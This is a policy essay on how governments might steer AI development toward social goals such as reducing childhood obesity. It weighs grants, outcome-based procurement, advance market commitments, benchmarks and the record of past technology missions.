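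Most social problems fall somewhere between these two. The veterans' department wants AI to predict which of its patients are at risk of suicide or homelessness. It has worked with the Energy Department since 2016. Their research has led to more than 50 scientific publications, and clinics have used some of the discoveries about suicide and prostate cancer. A prediction can help a social worker call the right person in time, but it can't supply social workers or affordable flats. If a city has no affordable flats, a more accurate model will better identify who is about to lose their home but won't help house them.

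Supporters of goal-setting can accept all this. Ulnicane complains that governments present AI as the fix for a problem when it should be one part of the response. Jung treats AI this way by dividing a goal into parts and then looking for the ones where AI could help. Powell and Jung add that governments can't simply pick a sector and fund innovation in it, because they need people who work in the sector to help define a specific goal. A plan of this kind for veterans might set a target for the number who become homeless, pay for housing and staff, and use AI to decide whom to call first. The target would apply to the whole plan, and officials could drop the software if it didn't help.

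### What happens after AI suggests an answer

Even when a problem is purely scientific, AI may speed up only part of the work. If it makes ideas easier to produce but no easier to test, testing becomes the bottleneck.

Suppose a laboratory thinks of 100 promising compounds a year and has the staff and equipment to test 50. With AI it thinks of 1,000, but it can still test only 50, so it gains only if AI also helps it pick better ones. If one in 50 used to work and the compounds chosen with AI succeed three times as often, the laboratory finds three useful compounds a year instead of one. That is a threefold gain from a tenfold increase in ideas. To get more out of AI, the laboratory would have to expand its testing too.

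A longer backlog can therefore be a sign of success, since having too many good ideas to test is better for a scientist than having none. It becomes a problem when a government funds the ideas but neglects to fund testing them.

The Genesis Mission includes some work on testing. One of its challenges is to build laboratories where AI-directed robots run experiments day and night, and several other challenges depend on such laboratories. These could ease the testing bottleneck for materials and chemicals. They would help less with medicines, because many candidates fail only after years of work, and a trial has to last long enough to show whether patients get better. Halving drug development time would require faster trials as well as faster discovery.

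There can also be a lot of work to do before AI starts. Gil told Wilkinson that preparing existing scientific data for AI would take "a huge amount of effort." Klein credits this kind of slow, unglamorous work for AlphaFold.

Most delays on the electricity grid are outside the laboratory. One Genesis project, GridFM 2.0, aims to simulate up to a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours. Planners could use it to find the best route for a new power line in an afternoon. Someone would then have to get the permits, settle with the landowners and build the line. The Energy Department itself describes the companies that run the grid as risk-averse. A government that wants electricity bills to fall by 10 percent also has to deal with these delays.

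Tools against childhood obesity are also slow to test. AI could design a hundred school programmes in a day, but researchers would need schools willing to try them and several years to see whether the children stayed healthier.

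## How can a government steer a technology it does not build?

A government that wants more software tools against childhood obesity can pay developers to build them, give developers data or computing power, promise to buy the finished tools, or pass a rule that creates customers for them. Each option changes a different factor in a developer's decision to build, so officials first need to know what is holding a project back.

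### From a national goal to a job for a developer

Healthy life expectancy, the number of years a person can expect to live in good health, is declining in the UK, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Shifting left to prevention* (2026). IPPR has proposed two missions to improve it. In February 2025, Jung suggested raising it by ten years by 2035. Two months later, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan suggested halving the gap in healthy life expectancy between England's richest and poorest regions by the same date. These missions could conflict. A diet app that appeals mostly to well-off professionals would help with the first but make the second harder.

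The first is also close to impossible, because it would require adding a year of healthy life for every year that passes. Even an excellent programme to prevent childhood obesity would barely change the national figure by 2035, because a child who is ten today will still be under 20, much younger than the age at which people usually develop diabetes or heart disease.

Smaller targets can show results sooner. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan break the mission into problems specific enough for a company to work on, such as the food that surrounds young people. England already weighs most children at the start and end of primary school, so officials could set a target for the percentage who are obese when they leave and see within a few years whether that percentage was falling. Australia's national science agency similarly divides its mission to cut the impact of drought by 30 percent by 2030 into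 separate problem statements for farms, regions and the management of risk.

Someone still has to find the part of a problem that AI could help with. Suppose school cooks can plan healthy, cheap meals, but children don't eat them. A developer could write software that plans menus within the budget and learns from what comes back uneaten. Powell and Jung would place engineers in schools, hospitals and councils to look for such problems and try out ideas with staff before ministers spent large sums. Britain's justice ministry has already tested this approach.

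### Making development cheaper

A grant pays part of the cost before anyone knows whether a product will work, which suits risky ideas and small firms that couldn't survive a failure. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cite evaluations from several countries in which grants for particular technologies or problems led to more radical inventions, while broad schemes for small firms were better at spreading existing ones. They want Innovate UK, Britain's innovation agency, to tie more of its grants to missions. When they wrote, the agency had no full account of how its funding related to the government's wider aims.

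A tax credit usually steers less, because the company still chooses the project. If the company could make a profit of £20 million from a diagnostic tool or £2 million from a prevention tool, and each cost £10 million to develop, a 20 percent credit would add £2 million to either profit and the company would still pick diagnosis. If only prevention qualified, the credit would have to exceed £18 million, nearly twice the cost of developing the tool. Such a credit would also give companies a reason to relabel ordinary products as prevention. Lower development costs can make a narrowly unprofitable prevention project profitable, but they won't make prevention the most profitable choice while buyers pay so little for it.

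Subsidies often pay for things that would have happened anyway. The American government offered buyers of electric cars a tax credit of up to $7,500, and research that Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cite found that sales would have been about 29 percent lower without it. They count this as a success, but it also means that about 71 percent of buyers would have bought an electric car without the credit. If every buyer received the full amount, the government spent nearly $26,000 for each additional car. An official who awards grants can ask a company what it would do without the money, but the company has an incentive to say it would do nothing.

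Governments can also give developers time on public supercomputers, and Jung and Srinivasa Desikan would give priority to companies working on missions. This could greatly help a laboratory that trains its own model to design drugs. It would do little for the school-menu company, which could build on an existing model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, as many British AI firms already seem to do. Ministers who have just bought a lot of computing power may offer it to everyone, including projects whose main difficulty is finding schools willing to take part.

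### Data that anyone can use

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, a problem scientists had worked on for 50 years. DeepMind trained the system on roughly 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank. Researchers had worked these out one at a time and shared them in this public database, partly because journals and funders came to require it.

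No single company would have paid for all those experiments, since its rivals would have benefited too. Once the data existed, the problem became attractive to a company with good engineers and a lot of computing power. Scientists had also made success easy to recognise. Since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have given teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published. The organisers then compare the teams' predictions with the real shapes.

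A similar dataset for childhood obesity might link children's weights to school menus, local shops and opportunities for exercise. The Royal Society's *The shift to prevention* (2026) calls for heavy investment in data infrastructure so that the NHS can use AI and wearable devices to keep people well, while still paying for treatment.

Health data are harder to collect and share than protein structures. Children's records are sensitive, and what works in one town may fail in another, whereas protein structures raise no privacy concerns and a given protein folds the same way everywhere. The families whom doctors see least also leave the fewest records, so a model trained on those records would have the least data on the people the mission is meant to help. A snack company could also use the same open data for the opposite purpose, to work out where to advertise crisps.

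### Paying for results

Public bodies usually buy a product, such as a software licence. With outcomes-based procurement, they pay for a result and let the supplier decide how to achieve it. This influences what developers choose to work on more directly than a grant does, because the developer of a health tool, for example, earns money when the tool keeps people healthy.

The largest current test for technology of this kind is ACCESS, a voluntary ten-year trial begun in July 2026 by Medicare, the US program that mainly covers people over 65. *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments* (Sutton and Shiff, 2025) explains that companies and clinics receive a fixed amount for looking after each patient with certain chronic conditions. They earn all of it only if patients meet measurable goals, such as lower blood pressure or less pain. The companies and clinics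 can use apps, connected devices or AI, or see patients in person.

For a group of conditions that includes obesity and prediabetes, the payment is $360 per patient in the first period and $180 in the next, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. Medicare pays 80 percent and the patient pays the rest. The first year's payment comes to $30 a month, which covers only a few minutes of a doctor's time, so the low payment pushes companies toward software. Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* that the trial will expand in 2027 to lung disease, addiction and giving up smoking.

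American officials want to go further and pay by results for AI used in prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes their plan, published in November 2026. Medicare has no single standard way to pay for AI, and hospitals have tended to favour administrative tools because the savings are more reliable. This supports the idea that prevention is neglected partly because of what public insurers agree to pay for.

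Payment by results can reward the wrong companies. People often sign up for help when their blood pressure is unusually high, and some of them would improve without treatment. A company can also recruit patients who are easy to treat. ACCESS will publish results adjusted for how ill each company's patients were, which should help, though no adjustment can account for everything a company knows about the people it recruits. Weight and blood pressure are also only signs of health, and a patient who meets a weight target in December could regain all the weight by spring.

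Better results don't always save money. An earlier Medicare programme paid kidney specialists partly by results. In 2023 it raised the number of patients who began dialysis in the best way by 31 percent and the use of home dialysis by 10 percent. But Medicare's net spending rose by $304.8 million, mostly because of the incentive payments, according to *Nephrologists Weigh Wins, Losses From 5 Years of Value-Based Kidney Care* (McNulty, 2026). Another Medicare programme, which rewards groups of doctors and hospitals for keeping down the cost of care, returned $2.5 billion to Medicare in 2025, according to *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth* (LaPointe, 2026). The kidney programme may still have been worthwhile, since patients can gain from care that costs more, but a minister shouldn't promise that prevention will save enough to cover its cost.

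British law has allowed more buying of this kind since February 2025, when the Procurement Act came into force. The obstacle now is mostly habit. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan quote the National Audit Office, which found that departments often go to market with poorly defined requirements and put too much weight on low cost. They suggest that the government start with a few large contracts a year and a central fund to share the risk. Finland has a national centre that advises public buyers. Some Finnish municipalities specified how little energy a new building should use and left the design to the suppliers.

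### A promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet

In an advance market commitment, the government promises to buy a set quantity at a set price if anyone makes a product that meets a stated standard. Operation Warp Speed worked partly like this. Its contracts typically required a vaccine to be at least 50 percent effective and authorised by the medicines regulator.

Here is how such a promise might work for the school-menu software, with invented figures.

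| Term | Promise |
|---|---|
| Standard | In a trial across 100 schools, 10 percent fewer children leave obese than in similar schools without the software |
| Price | £150 per child |
| Quantity | 200,000 children |
| Total cost if a product passes | £30 million |

Suppose the software costs £10 million to develop and £50 per child to run. Without the promise, schools would buy it for perhaps 60,000 children at the same price. The company would earn £6 million after running costs, which is less than the development cost, so it wouldn't start. With the promise, it would earn £20 million after running costs if the software passed, and lose its £10 million if the software failed. The project is therefore worthwhile if the company thinks the software has a better than even chance of passing. If the government raised the price to £200, a chance better than one in three would be enough.

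The government pays only for the trial if nobody passes. Otherwise, it can calculate the cost for each child who avoids obesity. If 22 of every 100 children would otherwise leave school obese, cutting that rate by 10 percent across 200,000 children means 4,400 fewer obese children. The cost is about £6,800 for each of them at the lower price and £9,100 at the higher one. Officials can compare these figures with the cost of achieving the same result through free fruit or sports clubs.

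The government has to set the terms before anyone knows what the product will cost, which is especially hard with AI. If, a year after the promise, a new general model cut the cost of development to £1 million, the government would still owe £30 million, and the company would keep £19 million of it. The government could set a price that falls over time, but a company that expects a lower price needs a better chance of success before it will invest. The standard can also be wrong. Children might lose weight during a one-year trial and regain it at secondary school, after the government has paid.

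### Mandates, public models and exams

A mandate creates customers by law, so companies and their buyers pay most of the cost and the government pays little. Under Britain's zero-emission vehicle rule, carmakers must ensure that a rising share of the new cars they sell produce no emissions. Powell and Jung propose similar rules for AI. One would require a rising share of data centres to use AI to shift their electricity demand away from peak hours. Another would require independent expert audits of high-risk AI products, which would create a market for auditing tools.

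Mandates work best when officials can count the thing they want, as they can with electric cars. The data centre proposal is flawed because it specifies the method. A data centre that cut its peak demand with batteries and a timer would help the grid just as much but wouldn't comply, while one that installed AI software and hardly used it might comply. A better rule would limit demand at peak hours. It is hard to think of a good mandate for obesity software. A rule that every school must use some would guarantee sales for products that don't work.

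A publicly owned model, like the one Klein proposes, would let a government offer developers a stable price and decide who gets access. The main risk is that the model falls behind and developers ignore it while taxpayers keep paying for it. For countries that can't compete at the frontier, Powell and Jung see merit in the cheaper strategy of waiting to see which inventions prove valuable and then finding an inexpensive way to reproduce them. They also favour support for open-source models, which others can use and modify with few restrictions, and for small models that run on local devices. Cheap access gives developers more projects to choose from but doesn't determine which ones they pursue. Unless the government set conditions, an advertising agency could use a public model as easily as a school could.

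AI companies also compete for high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, would use this rivalry for public purposes. In The Regulatory Review's *It's Time for Humanity's Best Exam for AI*, he proposes a benchmark made of social problems. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult existing test. The tasks might include detecting early diabetic eye disease with more than 95 percent accuracy, designing three new antibiotics within a year, or predicting local flash floods six hours ahead. A consortium of scientists, charities and civil society groups would choose and update the tasks.

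This would be cheap, and CASP shows that a good public test can focus researchers on a hard problem. But a badly designed test can misdirect them. If four in every 100 people screened have the eye disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is 96 percent accurate but misses every patient. Frazier expects complex, realistic tasks and expert reviewers to make such tricks harder, but more realistic tasks take longer to mark. One task Frazier suggests is to produce learning plans that raise pupils' results by two grade levels. Checking those plans would require finding real pupils and waiting months, so companies would probably prefer tests they can pass before their next product launch.

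### Which uses need steering at all?

Jung would have governments set missions only where a society has a clear goal that companies are neglecting. Governments would slow the rollout and learn where nobody yet knows what to aim for, and leave other uses to existing regulators.

All three approaches could apply to the same health goal. Medical device regulators can deal with software that reads scans. Reducing childhood obesity is a clear goal that, by IPPR's count of firms, has attracted little development, so it suits a mission. AI companions for lonely older people might improve their health or damage it, so a government could start with a limited release and study the users.

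A government that leaves AI to regulators still has work to do. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge programme ai@cam, argues that a country need not choose between regulation and innovation, because much of the innovation people hope for can't happen without trustworthy institutions to evaluate AI. Powell and Jung describe such a gap in Britain, which regulates clinical AI closely but has hardly any standards for wellbeing apps, so people have trouble finding the ones that work.

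The approaches overlap. In one table, Jung leaves AI for pharmaceuticals to existing regulators, but a diagram in the same paper includes better drug discovery in the health mission. Both can be right, because a regulator can check whether a new drug is safe while a mission pays companies to look for drugs that few patients would buy. It makes more sense to apply the approaches to particular problems than to whole industries.

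Slowing a technology down needs the most care. A government might limit a companion app to 50,000 users for a year and require the company to report how much time users spend with the app and with other people. If officials don't decide beforehand what they want to find out, the limit could turn into a permanent ban, or users could move to a foreign app whose maker reports nothing.

### Market power and the profits from AI

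Powell and Jung argue that governments will struggle to direct AI while a few companies dominate it. Nvidia has roughly 80 percent of the market for specialised AI chips, and the dominant cloud computing companies increasingly decide which AI products reach consumers. Mazzucato and the economist Tommaso Valletti make a similar case in *Governing AI for the public interest* (The Jordan Times, 2025). They put the combined cloud computing share of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at 67 percent, and would consider reversing Google's purchase of DeepMind.

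Competition policy would help a government steer AI in some cases. If a dominant cloud company charges too much, the school-menu software costs more to run, and a public buyer gets less for its money. If Google's search engine shows people only Google's own health tool, a better one may never find users. But competition wouldn't create a market for prevention, because fifty small companies would have as much trouble charging for it as one large one. And a very large company built AlphaFold. An independent DeepMind might have built it too, but it would have needed to find the money elsewhere.

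Sharing the gains from AI has less to do with goal-setting. Powell and Jung want public funds to hold stakes in AI companies and pay some of the returns to citizens, especially those most likely to lose their jobs. That dividend would be the same whether the profits came from antibiotics or advertisements. Mazzucato and Valletti would put a windfall tax on digital platforms and spend it on open-source AI and public innovation. Sharing gains and setting goals are more closely connected when the state pays for development. If a £10 million grant helps a company build a profitable product, taxpayers have a good claim to part of the profit, and the government can write that into the grant.

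IPPR has a political reason for combining these measures in one programme, since voters may care more about who gets rich from AI than about childhood obesity. But each measure needs its own argument, because evidence that the cloud market is too concentrated doesn't show that ministers can choose good missions.

### Countries without a leading AI company

A handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models. A country like Britain or Germany can't tell those companies what to build, so it might seem to have little influence.

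Jung replies that AI creates value only when combined with knowledge of a field, skilled staff, infrastructure, private data and customers' trust. As AI gets cheaper, these become the bottleneck, and governments can influence many of them. Britain, for example, is strong in the life sciences and Germany in manufacturing. Jung also expects much of the profit to go to businesses that apply AI well, wherever the model comes from.

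This argument is convincing for the school-menu software. The developer can rent a model from any of several companies, but only British schools can supply the kitchens, the pupils and the permission to run a trial. A foreign AI company that wants to sell to the NHS also has to accept the NHS's terms.

The reply is weaker for goals that depend on the model itself. A country that rents its models has little influence over the values their developers give them. It can also lose access, as British safety testers briefly did in September 2026, and a hospital that relied on an American model might too. AI may also make expertise less scarce. If it learns most of what a German engineer knows, Germany will have less to bargain with, though it will still have its factories and the power to regulate them. Powell and Jung add that European countries would be in a stronger position if they acted together,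 because technology companies could hardly afford to leave the whole market.

### Public money in private models

Governments that rent AI also have to decide what they will let the supplier do. In *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, Privacy International, a British campaign group, compares today's spending on AI with past public support for oil, coal and tobacco. The British government has signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to improve public services, and one of its own tools, which sorts responses to public consultations, runs on an OpenAI model. Officials call such partnerships "collaborations" and avoid the word "procurement". The group worries most that people can't see how these systems store and use information about them, whether a company or the government built the tool.

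The comparison with tobacco is weak, because cigarettes harm people when they work as intended. But the worry about data does apply to a health mission. The school-menu company would want children's weights, and perhaps their medical records. Parents who don't trust it might refuse to take part, and the trial would miss some of the children it most needs to include.

Mazzucato and Valletti criticize governments for usually giving technology companies lucrative deals without conditions, and they cite the NHS's contract with the American data company Palantir as an example to avoid. In the school-menu contract, a government could require the company to keep children's records on public servers, never train other products on them, publish the trial results and let a rival take over the service. Some companies would charge more, but it would still be cheaper to settle these terms at the start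 than to add them later, because once thousands of schools plan their meals with one company's software, the government can no longer easily threaten to leave.

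## How well have governments done when they set goals for technology?

Governments were setting goals for technology long before AI, and decades of results offer evidence on whether officials choose well and whether they stop funding projects that fail. Much of the debate about those results is with Mariana Mazzucato, from whom IPPR borrowed the idea of a mission.

### Mazzucato's case for shaping markets

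In *Directing Growth*, Mazzucato (2025) argues that governments should do more than correct market failures. Markets result from what companies, public bodies and others decide to buy, fund and allow, so governments influence the direction of growth whether they mean to or not. She expects money to go to the wrong places if governments don't set that direction deliberately. By her figures, only 20 percent of finance in Britain and the United States reaches the productive economy, and the rest goes to finance, insurance and property. Fixing one market failure at a time won't produce a change as broad as the switch to clean energy, which affects how people travel, build and eat. She therefore wants governments to choose a goal and use grants, loans, purchasing and rules to give companies a reason to pursue it.

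Critics have long said that governments are bad at picking winners. Mazzucato replies that governments should "pick the willing" by supporting any company, whatever its industry, that will work toward the goal. The companies accept conditions in return for public money. KfW, Germany's public development bank, has tied loans for steelmakers to commitments to cut carbon emissions, and British support for the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine came with terms that limited profits during the pandemic.

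She is right that governments shape markets anyway, as the NHS does whenever it buys something. But choosing a direction deliberately won't necessarily turn out better than arriving at one by accident. Some of her evidence also concerns public investment in general, such as an official estimate that raising British public investment by 1 percent of GDP a year would raise output by 2.5 percent over 50 years. That estimate supports spending on road repairs as much as spending on missions.

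### A moon landing, a vaccine, an airliner and homelessness

In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the moon and bringing him back before the end of the decade, and NASA did it in July 1969. NASA was the only customer, and nobody outside the programme had to change their habits.

Operation Warp Speed began in May 2020 and aimed to have 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine by January 2021. The American government backed six candidates based on three technologies, because nobody knew which would work. Regulators authorised the first two that December, far faster than usual, but far fewer than 300 million doses were ready in January, and two of the six candidates never won American approval. The government was again the main buyer, but this time millions of people also had to agree to an injection, and many refused.

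Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together, was a technical success that lost money. According to Boudreaux's 2026 article *Mission Impossible*, in *Public Finance Review*, it cost more than $2 billion, took 14 years and never made a profit for either government. Only Air France and British Airways, which the two states owned, put it into regular service. Boudreaux contrasts it with Boeing's supersonic jet, which he says the company cancelled in 1971 because it saw that the plane wouldn't make money.

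That comparison is misleading. The American government was paying most of the development costs of Boeing's jet, and the project ended because Congress refused to keep paying. Britain and France had signed a treaty in 1962 that gave neither country a way out. So the example shows the value of being able to stop a project, an ability that both legislatures and companies can have.

The American effort to end homelessness had political consensus, much more money and methods that officials considered evidence-based. Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024), in *Seven Reasons Why Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies Seldom Work in Practice*, report that it hardly affected homelessness and that officials kept postponing and revising the targets. This is a fair verdict on the effort as a whole, since the federal count of homeless people rose from about 637,000 in January 2010 to about 771,000 in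 January 2024. But the number of homeless veterans fell by more than half over the same period, from about 74,000 to 33,000. The veterans' department already knew many of these people and could offer them caseworkers alongside federal rent vouchers.

| Programme | Kind of goal | Who had to use or accept the result | Clear finish? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Technical | NASA | Yes | Met on time |
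| Operation Warp Speed | Technical, then social | The government as buyer, then the public | Yes | Vaccines within a year, but too few doses at first |
| Concorde | Technical and commercial | Airlines and their passengers | For the aircraft, but not for its sales | It flew, at a loss |
| Ending homelessness | Social | Landlords, cities, charities and homeless people | Dates that kept moving | Failed overall, with large gains for veterans |

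Governments have failed at technical goals as well as social ones. The economist Richard Nelson asked in 1977 why a country that could put a man on the moon could not teach children in its ghettos to read. He later explained that nobody knew a clear path to solving problems like the second. That explains a good deal, but Concorde and the Metroliner, an American high-speed train project of the same years, also failed, though both were as technical as Apollo. Unlike Apollo, they had to attract paying passengers as well as work.

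### £2.6 billion of challenges

Four famous cases can't show how missions usually turn out. Britain's Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund provides better evidence. It began in 2017 and put £2.6 billion into 20 "challenges", including better batteries, cheaper nuclear power and earlier diagnosis of disease. *Impact Evaluation of the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund* (Puri, Urwick and colleagues, 2025) assessed the fund for UK Research and Innovation, which ran it.

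Companies invested £6.25 billion alongside the Fund, more than double the target of £2.82 billion. They would have spent some of that anyway, so the evaluators also compared companies in the Fund's collaborative projects with similar companies whose applications had failed. Three years after a project began, participants had attracted 57 percent more outside investment than the rejected companies, and for small firms the difference was 79 percent. The evaluators credit the Fund with about £1.2 billion of the £3.6 billion that participants raised. Rejected applicants are a much better comparison than companies in general because they wanted to do similar work, though the selectors presumably rejected some of them for being weaker.

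The technology advanced too. Engineers rate a technology's readiness from 1, a basic principle, to 9, a system proven in use. The projects with readiness data moved up about 2.4 levels on average, and a third reached level 7 or higher.

Few had reached customers on a large scale by the time of the evaluation. More than half of the participating organisations said a lack of money was holding them back, and Puri and colleagues recommend setting aside 15 to 20 percent of a programme's budget for late trials, certification and other steps toward the market. The effects on health were still largely unmeasured. Among the Fund's own representatives, 67 percent reported at least a limited effect on quality of life and health inequalities, but people who worked on a programme are poor judges of its effect on other people's health. A study of value for money was due to start only in January 2026.

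The challenge on earlier diagnosis helped create 22 platforms for storing data, and the number of British companies in precision medicine, which fits treatment to the individual patient, grew from 305 to 430 in four years. Puri and colleagues don't attribute that growth to the Fund alone. The figures also don't show whether doctors now find cancer sooner.

### Five missions without an owner

Labour won the British election of July 2024 on a promise of "mission-driven" government. The Institute for Government, a think tank, lists the five missions as growth, the NHS, clean energy, safer streets and opportunity. In December 2024 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, added milestones to make them more specific.

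The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* found that ministers had used "mission-led" so loosely that it could mean almost anything. They applied it to cost-cutting, moving offices and abolishing NHS England. A few trials went well, including Test, Learn and Grow, in which Whitehall worked with local councils and communities, but they never became a programme. When Starmer resigned in 2026, White wrote in *Keir Starmer failed to make government work better* that voters had never really noticed the government's milestones.

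Observers disagree about the cause. Patrick Diamond, a former head of policy planning in Downing Street, and Vijay Luthra, a former civil servant, argue in Civil Service World's *Good intentions were never the problem* that each mission needed an owner with authority over several departments, and that Starmer's government never created one. Newman, Ayres and Bates (2026), in *Why mission-led government is not the solution to UK's governability crisis*, think the trouble began with the idea itself, which researchers had developed mainly for science and technology but ministers treated as a way to coordinate a whole government. Joe Hill, in a post-mortem summarised in Policycraft's *Missions, impossible?*, criticises "institutional romanticism", the belief that a government can act as a single body with one purpose.

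If Diamond and Luthra are right, a later government could succeed by putting someone in charge of a mission and giving them the power to carry it out. Newman and colleagues' diagnosis is less hopeful for a mission on crime or opportunity, but it suggests that a mission to develop a drug has a better chance.

Starmer's missions weren't mainly about technology, so they are weak evidence on whether governments can steer it but better evidence on how long political goals last. Britain's AI plan of January 2025 took much of its direction from these missions, and within two years the country had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, with different priorities. The Cabinet Office's *Prime Minister puts public control, community regeneration and cost-of-living at the heart* (2026) announced three new taskforces in September, and PoliticsHome's *PM Confirms His Ten-Year Plan Will Be Published Before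 Christmas* (2026) reported that a longer plan would follow. A health goal for 2035 would have to survive several more such changes.

### Sixteen successes and four failures

Batbaatar, Larsson and colleagues (2024), in *The State of the Entrepreneurial State*, looked for studies that used any kind of data to describe missions. Most of what they found was pure theory, but 28 papers covered 49 missions around the world. Of these, 29 (59 percent) were still going, 16 (33 percent) had succeeded and 4 (8 percent) had failed, so four out of five finished missions succeeded.

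Few investors in risky projects do that well, so the figure probably reflects how researchers choose and describe cases more than how missions turn out.

Batbaatar and colleagues classified each mission by how the original paper described it, and none of the papers compared costs with benefits or considered other uses for the money. A mission could therefore count as a success however much it cost. The verdict can also depend on who is judging. In the Million Homes Program, Sweden's government set out to build a million homes in ten years, in a country of eight million people, and did. Sweden's innovation agency published a report calling the program "broadly successful", and Mazzucato agrees. Henrekson and colleagues consider it a disappointment because strict rent control kept homes scarce and many of the new ones didn't suit the people who lived in them.

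Researchers also hear more about successes than failures. Agencies publicise successes and document them well, while a failed project may leave few records. If 50 of 100 missions succeed, and researchers write about 20 of the successes and 5 of the failures, the published success rate will be 80 percent, the same as in the review. Scholars began calling some of the successes missions only afterwards, including the green revolution, which raised harvests in Mexico and South Asia.

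The 29 ongoing missions could include further failures that haven't been recognized, since only 25 of the 49 missions had a deadline and the rest can't be counted as late. If all the ongoing missions failed, the overall success rate would be 33 percent, and if they all succeeded it would be 92 percent. Batbaatar and colleagues conclude that nobody knows the true rate. They found that missions on technology and farming succeeded more often than those on social or ecological problems, which fits Nelson's explanation, but with only 20 finished cases the difference could easily be partly due to chance.

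The critics choose their cases too. The book behind Henrekson and colleagues' article contains three detailed case studies, all of them failures, and Boudreaux acknowledges that he offers no empirical evidence on whether missions work. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) reviewed recent research that takes more care to separate cause from coincidence, and found it more favourable to industrial policy than older work. But industrial policy usually means helping industries grow, and evidence that a government can do that doesn't show that it can reduce childhood obesity, for example.

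### What officials can't know

The economist Friedrich Hayek set out the classic version of the knowledge problem in a 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. In his example, tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else. Hardly any of them know why tin is scarce, and they don't need to. To get the same result by giving orders, a planner would have to know what each manufacturer uses tin for, what could replace it and how much trouble the switch would cause. Much of this knowledge exists only in the heads of people on the spot, and it is out of date by the time anyone writes it down.

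Boudreaux builds on Hayek to argue that entrepreneurs learn from profits and losses which inventions people want, and that governments lack this information when they set missions. He expects markets to turn to green technology without government direction, because fossil fuels will become more expensive as they run out and many customers prefer clean products. But the price of coal reflects its scarcity and not the damage from its smoke, and there may be enough coal left to do a great deal of damage. Hayek's argument works less well where prices leave out relevant information, such as the harm from coal smoke or the benefit of preventing diabetes in a child.

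Officials are no wiser when prices are missing, though. When President Nixon declared war on cancer in 1971, leading researchers pointed out that scientists knew too little about the disease to meet his goals. Brazil's government tried to create a shipbuilding industry although, according to Henrekson and colleagues, the country lacked the necessary skills.

Governments can avoid much of the difficulty by leaving the method open, as Mazzucato recommends. A government can know that obesity is harmful without knowing which software would reduce it, but it still has to judge whether a solution is feasible and how much to spend. The OECD describes a related trade-off, in which a mission has to be broad enough to avoid dictating the solution but specific enough for people to act on.

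### Who gets to write the mission

Suppose a government plans to spend £60 million on a mission, and three companies expect to share the money equally. Each stands to gain £20 million, so each can afford to hire people to influence the terms. In a country of 60 million people, the mission costs an average of £1 per person, and hardly anyone will read the consultation document. A mission can therefore serve companies better than the public even if nobody breaks a law.

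Officials also need help from the industry they want to change. The National Audit Office (2021), Britain's public spending watchdog, reported that UK Research and Innovation invited potential bidders from business and academia to suggest problems for the Challenge Fund, and that ministers then approved the choice. People who work on batteries know which battery problems are ready to be solved, but they are unlikely to suggest that the money would be better spent in another area, such as buses.

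The OECD, which favours missions, calls this danger "mission capture" and warns that established companies tend to resist changes that threaten their position. Henrekson and colleagues believe it happened to Nixon's war on cancer, in which interest groups shifted attention from prevention to patents and profitable treatments. If they are right, the mission reproduced the bias that government goal-setting for health is supposed to correct.

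Mazzucato relies on conditions and capable officials to prevent this. She also dismisses public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as companies do. She has written that its founders offered no empirical evidence for it, but Boudreaux points to a 1975 study by the economist William Niskanen that tested the theory and found signs of overspending and inefficiency. But even a selfless official can be misled if everyone who understands the subject works for the companies applying for money.

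Juhász and Lane (2024) argue that industrial policy can succeed, but is more likely to fail when a government attempts more than its institutions can handle. For example, a health ministry with ten good buyers might manage one obesity contract well, but be outmanoeuvred by suppliers if it tried to manage twenty.

### Stopping too late, and stopping too soon

Suppose a government has spent £900 million on an aircraft. Finishing it would cost another £300 million, and sales would bring in £200 million. The government should stop, because continuing would lose a further £100 million, however much it has already spent. But the minister would then have to explain where the £900 million went, and can leave that to a successor by continuing the project. Company managers face the same temptation and sometimes give in to it until their lenders and shareholders lose patience, but a state can keep funding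 a project from taxes for much longer.

At least four of the 49 missions that Batbaatar and colleagues reviewed ran past their original deadlines. The reviewers also point out that it is hard to hold any one person accountable when a mission fails.

Governments are supposed to use evaluation to detect failures that a company would notice from its losses. Mazzucato distrusts ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it counts direct effects and misses wider ones, such as inventions that other people build on. Her complaint is fair, since a cost-benefit study of the Protein Data Bank in the 1970s would not have included AlphaFold. But a different use of the same money might have had surprising benefits too. Henrekson and colleagues cite a study by Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley that found Apollo did no more for the economy than similar government spending elsewhere would have done. This doesn't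 make Apollo a failure, since growth wasn't its purpose, but it undermines the common claim that missions pay for themselves through spin-offs.

Starmer's missions had the opposite problem and faded within two years. Concorde had a treaty, factories and thousands of workers to protect it, while nobody's job depended on a mission called "opportunity". Governments seem to keep projects that have powerful defenders and drop those that don't, largely regardless of whether they work. Puri and colleagues recommend awards of five to seven years for large projects, with reviews along the way and more money only if the results justify it. This would protect good projects from a change of minister, provided someone is willing to fail a project at its review.

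### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described another difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a society can change it cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built their lives and businesses around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

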